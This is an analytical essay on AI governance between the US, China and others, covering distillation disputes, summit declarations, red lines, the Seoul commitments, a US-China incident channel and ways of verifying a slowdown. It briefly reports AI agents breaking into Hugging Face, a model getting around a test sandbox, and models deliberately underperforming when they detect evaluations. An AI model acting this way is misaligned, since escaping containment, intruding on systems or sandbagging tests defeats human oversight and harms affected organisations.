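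Amodei had asked for something like this rule as part of a bargain in which the United States would use a longer lead to develop AI more slowly. The US government tightened the controls, and later that week the president told a summit in China that he would not let anyone stifle AI. Any Chinese official who expected the United States to contain China without slowing its own AI development has been right so far, though this doesn't show that Amodei's motives were the ones the Global Times suspected.

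Distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, has caused a similar dispute. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this with its models in January 2025. On 23 February 2026, the day before it published version 3.0 of its scaling policy, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing the same with Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model.

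Anthropic presented this as a danger as well as a theft. A copied model can acquire some of Claude's skill in coding or reasoning without the safeguards around it, such as filters that block dangerous questions and staff who watch for suspicious accounts. The danger grows if the developer then publishes the model's weights. This argument is sound, but Anthropic also loses money when a rival copies Claude. It used the episode to argue for stricter chip controls, saying that distillation on such a scale needs advanced chips. To a Chinese developer, safety, profit and containing China all seem to be reasons for Anthropic to request those controls.

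### Does mentioning China change people's minds?

Politicians wouldn't keep mentioning China if they thought it had no effect. An experiment by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then both at the Center for the Governance of AI, comes close to testing this. In June 2018 they surveyed 2,000 American adults, all of whom read that the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. Some then read a short news article, which Zhang and Dafoe chose at random from three:

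- a national security official argued that the United States must invest heavily to stay ahead of China
- Elon Musk warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war
- Stephen Hawking made a similar warning and appealed to people's common humanity

Everyone then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

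The nationalist article changed very little. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, lowering agreement with more military investment by 27%. Many people also saw no conflict between cooperating with China and investing more in military AI, since 29% of those who wanted to cooperate also wanted to invest more.

This suggests that fear of a race may be easier to spread than fear of losing one. But the experiment can't show the effect of merely mentioning China, because the comparison group had also read about China. It also included no questions about regulating AI companies. And people who had already heard that a race was under way may have learned little more from an official who wanted to win it.

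A better test would be to ask half the sample whether companies should wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one, and ask the other half the same question with an added sentence saying that Chinese companies wouldn't have to wait. Everyone in the AI Policy Institute's poll on pacing without China heard the same question, so it can't show whether mentioning China changes people's answers.

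### Does place in the race predict attitude?

If place in the race determined attitude, leaders would want to slow down and followers would refuse. The people and institutions discussed so far fit this only partly:

| Who | Place | Stated view of catastrophic risk | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Leader | Serious and close | For, within the lead over China |
| Altman (OpenAI) | Leader | People could lose control of the future to AI | For |
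| Hassabis (Google) | Leader | Thinks Amodei's essay points in the right direction | Sympathetic, but wants more detail |
| Trump | Leader | A hoax | Against |
| Musk (xAI) | Follower | Serious | "Dario is right" |
| Zuckerberg (Meta) | Follower | Cites Meta's own delay of a model over safety | Implies an industry-wide one is unnecessary |
| Mensch (Mistral) | Follower | Science fiction | "Don't pace" |
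| Gao Wen (Peng Cheng Laboratory) | Follower | Would restrict systems that rewrite their own goals | Against |
| Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | Follower | AI could cause human extinction | Signed the 2023 call for a pause |
| Al Olama (UAE) | Follower | Real risks, but no general destruction | Against |

Whether someone is ahead or behind in the AI race predicts their view on a slowdown better than their view on the danger. Nearly all of those behind who run companies or advise governments oppose slowing down, whether they think the danger is imaginary, like Mensch, or want some restrictions, like Gao. However, the table isn't a random sample, and the one-word labels in its second column leave out large differences. Meta and Mistral are both behind, for example, but Meta can afford to spend far more on catching up.

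Musk is an exception to this pattern, but his statement that "Dario is right" committed him to nothing, and a slowdown by Anthropic and OpenAI would help xAI catch up. He has warned about AI for more than a decade, and in 2023 he both signed the letter calling for a six-month pause and founded xAI. His record suggests that he believes AI is dangerous but hasn't slowed his own work because of it.

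According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. If so, he has held back a model for safety reasons, which Musk, as far as anyone knows, has not done. Zuckerberg seems to object to a shared limit on the pace of AI development rather than to caution itself.

The Chinese scientists who worry about AI are harder for the theory to explain. Zeng signed a call for a pause even though China is behind and would lose by staying behind. He doesn't sell models and isn't responsible for China's growth rate, so a follower's incentives apply less to him than to his country. A person's job may matter more than their country's position in the race. Gao, who advises the government on AI strategy, has more reason than Zeng to care about who wins.

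Google is in the lead, and Hassabis is sympathetic to pacing, but according to Freedom Bunker, the company has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and one of its staff said in September that it was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. With a rival on pause, Google has an obvious chance to extend its lead.

### Money, beliefs and accidents

Commercial interest explains some of this. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* noted in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for dominance before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. A slowdown that bound all developers would protect their position, and a reputation for safety helps them sell AI to banks and hospitals. But the same motive should discourage a company from slowing down alone, and both companies did that for short periods. Commercial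 interest therefore explains their campaign for common rules better than it explains OpenAI's decision to cancel a flagship model.

Technical beliefs matter too. LeCun already doubted language models when he worked at Meta, long before he had a start-up in Paris, so his view doesn't seem to depend on his employer's place in the race. Expertise alone can't explain it either, since Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, have spent years warning about AI. Beliefs can also follow interests, as Mensch would find it hard to run Mistral if he agreed with Hubinger.

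Direct experience of accidents best explains when people changed their minds. Amodei went from ruling out a slowdown in January 2026 to calling for one in September, although China had not become more willing to stop. In between, the speed of progress had changed and Hugging Face had been broken into. OpenAI paused training twice, each time after an incident of its own.

Kimi may be a Chinese example. Concordia AI reported curbs on its use for cyber offence after Kimi K3 had got around the British sandbox. The timing doesn't prove that the incident led to the curbs, but it suggests that a follower may respond to an accident much as a leader does.

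Accidents don't persuade everybody. Trump still called the danger a hoax after the break-in, and Mensch blamed his competitors' negligence. People seem to learn more from an accident when their own model caused it.

This also makes it hard to tell whether a developer's view of pacing comes from its experience of accidents or its position in the race. The leaders have the most capable agents, so they have had most of the serious incidents, and a follower may be calm only because its models can't yet do much damage. Mistral hopes to narrow the gap soon. Commercial position will look like the better explanation if Mensch still rejects pacing after a Mistral model breaks into somebody else's computers, and experience will look like the better one if he changes his mind while Mistral is still behind.

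## What have these countries agreed on?

In 2023 China, France, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the United States signed a statement that AI could cause catastrophic harm. None has since promised another country that it would slow AI down. They have supported a scientific report and endorsed some vague declarations, and a few of their companies have made voluntary promises. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, though they haven't defined "incident".

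### The Bletchley Declaration and the reports that followed

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and 28 countries and the European Union signed its declaration. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and mentions problems of control as well as misuse. The signatories resolved to study the risks together, to write policies suited to their own circumstances and to keep meeting, and they have met again since.

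On the second day of the summit, a smaller group went further and agreed that governments should take part in testing powerful models before and after release. France and Mistral joined, but China and the Gulf states did not.

In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries, including France, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and the United States, agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks in time for the Paris summit. China attended but didn't sign. The Paris summit ended without the thresholds, and an agreement to slow AI development would need very similar ones.

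Bletchley also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence chaired by Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel. For the first edition, China nominated Zeng Yi, and France nominated Guillaume Avrin, its national coordinator for AI. The panel comments on drafts, but the report makes no policy recommendations, so a government does not endorse a policy by nominating someone.

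The 2026 edition concludes that current systems lack the abilities to cause loss of control but are improving in relevant areas, and that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. Mensch and Amodei could both accept that conclusion. Bengio confirmed to Time magazine that the United States, which had backed the previous edition, still declined to back this one. China stayed on the panel. By this weak measure, China was more willing than the United States in early 2026 to be associated with a shared account of the dangers.

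The Delhi summit declaration, later the same month, had wider support. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed it, including China, France and the United States. The United States had refused to sign the Paris summit declaration a year earlier. The Delhi declaration was easier to endorse because it supports voluntary cooperation, such as a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, and does not limit any model or require anyone to test one. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

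### Scientists who signed together

Scientists have agreed on more than their governments, though they can't bind anyone. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023, bring together mainly Chinese and Western researchers. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024 they proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help
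- take action to increase its power and influence unduly
- help someone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out serious cyberattacks on its own
- consistently mislead its developers about its abilities or its likelihood of crossing the other lines

The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi, as well as Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang of ByteDance. The last two signatures matter because Chinese executives rarely talk about loss of control in public.

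The first red line is close to Amodei's proposed limit on recursive self-improvement and the exception Gao Wen made in Hong Kong. It is also the hardest to apply. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but with the company's approval and help, so arguably Anthropic hasn't crossed it. At later dialogues, the scientists tried to make the lines more usable. In Venice in September 2024 they called for research on how countries could verify each other's safety claims, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they asked for specific, verifiable red lines.

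The French contribution to the Global Call for AI Red Lines was mostly in organising it, through CeSIA and its director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie. The appeal's best-known Middle Eastern signatory is probably the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. By early December 2026, a few weeks before the appeal's deadline, governments had not reached the agreement it asked for.

A month after the Global Call, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Yao, Zhang and Harari signed it. Mensch and LeCun signed neither appeal.

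Zhang, who doesn't expect truly autonomous general intelligence before about 2040, may have found the statement easy to sign because a ban on something so distant wouldn't interrupt anyone's work for a long time. An American developer who expects such intelligence within two or three years would give up much more. So two people can support the same ban and still disagree about whether to change anything this year.

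### The promise made in Seoul

Companies made a more specific promise at the Seoul summit, where sixteen of them, later joined by four others, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, explain how it would stay below that level, and publish this as a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

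Six of the 20 companies are Chinese, French or Emirati. According to METR's list, this is how they stood at the end of 2025:

| Company | Country | Published the promised framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | China | No |
| MiniMax | China | No |
| 01.AI | China | No |
| Mistral AI | France | No |
| G42 | UAE | Yes, in February 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | No |

Only one of these six signatories kept the Seoul promise, compared with 11 of the other 14, most of them American. Mistral must now write a framework for European regulators anyway. Zhipu's record is the most disappointing, because its chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines two months before the company made the promise in Seoul.

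DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot never signed the Seoul commitments, so they did not break them. Counting frameworks makes Zhipu look worse than DeepSeek, although Zhipu at least accepted the principle.

The Seoul commitments make no exception for a developer whose rivals are careless. The current policy of Anthropic, an American company, makes its promise to delay depend on what competitors do, which seems weaker than what it signed in Seoul. A breach would be hard to prove, since each company defines "intolerable" risk for itself.

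### What Washington and Beijing say they agreed

American and Chinese officials first discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 and did not do so again until September 2026, when they began a new dialogue. China's commerce ministry said its first session took place during the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, chaired the session.

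This has one advantage because trade officials from the two countries meet often and already know each other. But it also makes AI safety part of the same negotiations as tariffs and chips, where either side could withhold cooperation on safety to gain something else.

The two governments announced the results after the summit between Trump and Xi on 24 and 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ in small ways:

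| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Alerts | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the American title doesn't mean that the two sides are discussing machines far cleverer than people. Trump also wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

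American officials described more ambitious plans in November. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Trump said on the day of the meeting that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details.

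The president's promise of joint guardrails was new. The day before, he had told the summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "globalist" regulation. The two positions may be compatible if he dislikes rules written by many countries but will accept a bargain with Xi. Alternatively, he may not have thought much about what the guardrails would be.

China's account of the Shenzhen talks is vaguer. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry didn't mention limits on military systems. No written statement from the talks contains the military agreement, so the only evidence for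 it is Bessent's word.

Even if he described the understanding accurately, nobody knows what it requires. It might let a commander approve a whole operation and leave the individual strikes to a machine, or it might require him to confirm each strike. The governments would also have to decide which operations count as major, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more kinds of weapons, but its wording is less definite.

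The military understanding between the United States and China also does not restrict their race to develop AI. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Taiwan's UDN reported in November that the two sides had confirmed the promised second session for the 27th, but by early December neither government appears to have announced that it took place. It may have gone ahead quietly. A short delay wouldn't mean much, since UDN also says the original plan was only to meet in the fourth quarter. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

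### What is an incident?

The incident channel is the most practical part of the arrangement but the least finished. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

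VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* asked three American specialists what might count as an AI incident. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge expected an alert when an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the two sides would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson named accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, as well as deliberate attacks that use AI.

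None of them offered a complete definition, but their suggestions lead to different results in real cases:

| Case | Triolo | Chan | Sisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Alert | Probably no alert, since the damage was small | Alert |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 gets around a sandbox in a British test | No alert, if it reached nothing in China or the United States | No alert | Alert |
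| Hackers use Claude for an espionage campaign | Probably an alert | Depends on the damage | Alert |

Under Chan's threshold, officials would rarely have to use the channel, so they would take an alert seriously. But the threshold would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, the clearest warning so far. A hospital benefits more from hearing about a dangerous kind of agent a month before it loses its computers than from a warning afterward.

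The espionage case is also awkward because Anthropic linked the hackers to the Chinese state, so Washington would have been alerting the government it suspected. A channel works better for accidents, which both sides want to stop, than for attacks that one side may have ordered.

A government can also only share incidents it knows about. Triolo said both countries would first need to make their big AI companies report serious incidents to their own governments. China has had such a rule for cybersecurity incidents since 2025, but the United States has no general federal rule for AI incidents. California requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, but the reports go to the state's emergency services office. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the Chinese government might find out before the White House.

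Even a well-designed channel works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks an AI channel could survive periods of tension if the two sides can protect the sensitive information they send through it. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. Exchanging reports of small incidents would be one way to build that habit, which is a reason for a lower threshold than Chan's.

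In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article for the Chinese magazine Caixin, the law scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries move on to prevention and discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent said he expected something similar. One weakness of the proposal, which Al Bannai's shares, is that it would cover release but not training.

### What a verified slowdown would need

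An alert comes after something has gone wrong, but a slowdown would require each side to know what the other is doing day to day. The two sides would therefore have to agree on what to measure.

Computing power is the easiest thing to measure. The total used in a training run is roughly

C = N × r × u × t

where *N* is the number of chips, *r* the number of operations each can do per second, *u* the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and *t* the time in seconds. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. If it achieves 40% of that, a training run of 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk, takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A company with 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days, and one with 10,000 would need more than nine months. The larger data centre would draw something like 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites and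 power companies.

A cap on computing power would therefore be reasonably easy to police at first, but it would get harder as developers find ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the number of operations needed falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. A fixed cap would then allow far more capable models than the parties intended, so they would have to keep negotiating lower caps.

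Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. A developer would give inspectors a record of its training runs, and the inspectors would take some chips at random and check that the snapshots matched the record. If a secret run uses a fraction *f* of the registered chips, the chance of catching it by inspecting *n* of them is

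P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

For a run on 10,000 chips out of a million, *f* is 1%, and inspecting 300 chips would catch it about 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but it holds only for registered chips. Inspectors could not catch a run on smuggled chips, or on Huawei chips that China never declared.

Members of the US Congress want exported chips to report their location, according to Zaobao's *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触* (2026). The same technology could help keep a register of chips, but China has little reason to welcome it in this form. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the company's chips contained tracking functions and back doors. Washington would presumably object just as strongly if Beijing asked to track the chips in OpenAI's data centres, but a mutual agreement would have to cover chips in both countries.

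People actually fear capability, which is much harder to measure. The two countries would need common tests for hacking, biology and autonomous research, but they could hardly share all the questions, because a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon reveals something about how to make one. Some models already score lower on purpose when they detect a test, so a developer that wanted to cheat might not have to instruct its model to score lower.

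A limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still to check. If both countries adopted Amodei's waiting period, no company could use a new model for research on its successor for 60 days. But the chips that run models for customers can also run experiments, and the two uses look much the same from outside the building. Inspectors would need reliable records of which model did which work. A hardware record like TRACE, which TII is helping to develop for a different purpose, might provide some of these records.

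Some organization would also have to carry out the inspections, and China's World AI Cooperation Organization looks like a candidate on paper. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, and Arab 48 also lists Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries.

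Neither outlet names France, the United States, Israel or any Gulf state, although neither prints the full list. The stated aims are cooperation and "healthy and orderly" development, and they don't mention inspections. An American company would be unlikely to let in inspectors from an organisation based in Shanghai, and a Chinese company wouldn't trust one based in Washington.

Arms control is a more promising precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Magna, Utah. They checked what left the factories but learned fairly little about how the missiles worked. An AI equivalent would let an inspector confirm the size of a training run without seeing the model's weights. Researchers have designs for this, but the two governments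 haven't yet said publicly which officials would be the points of contact.
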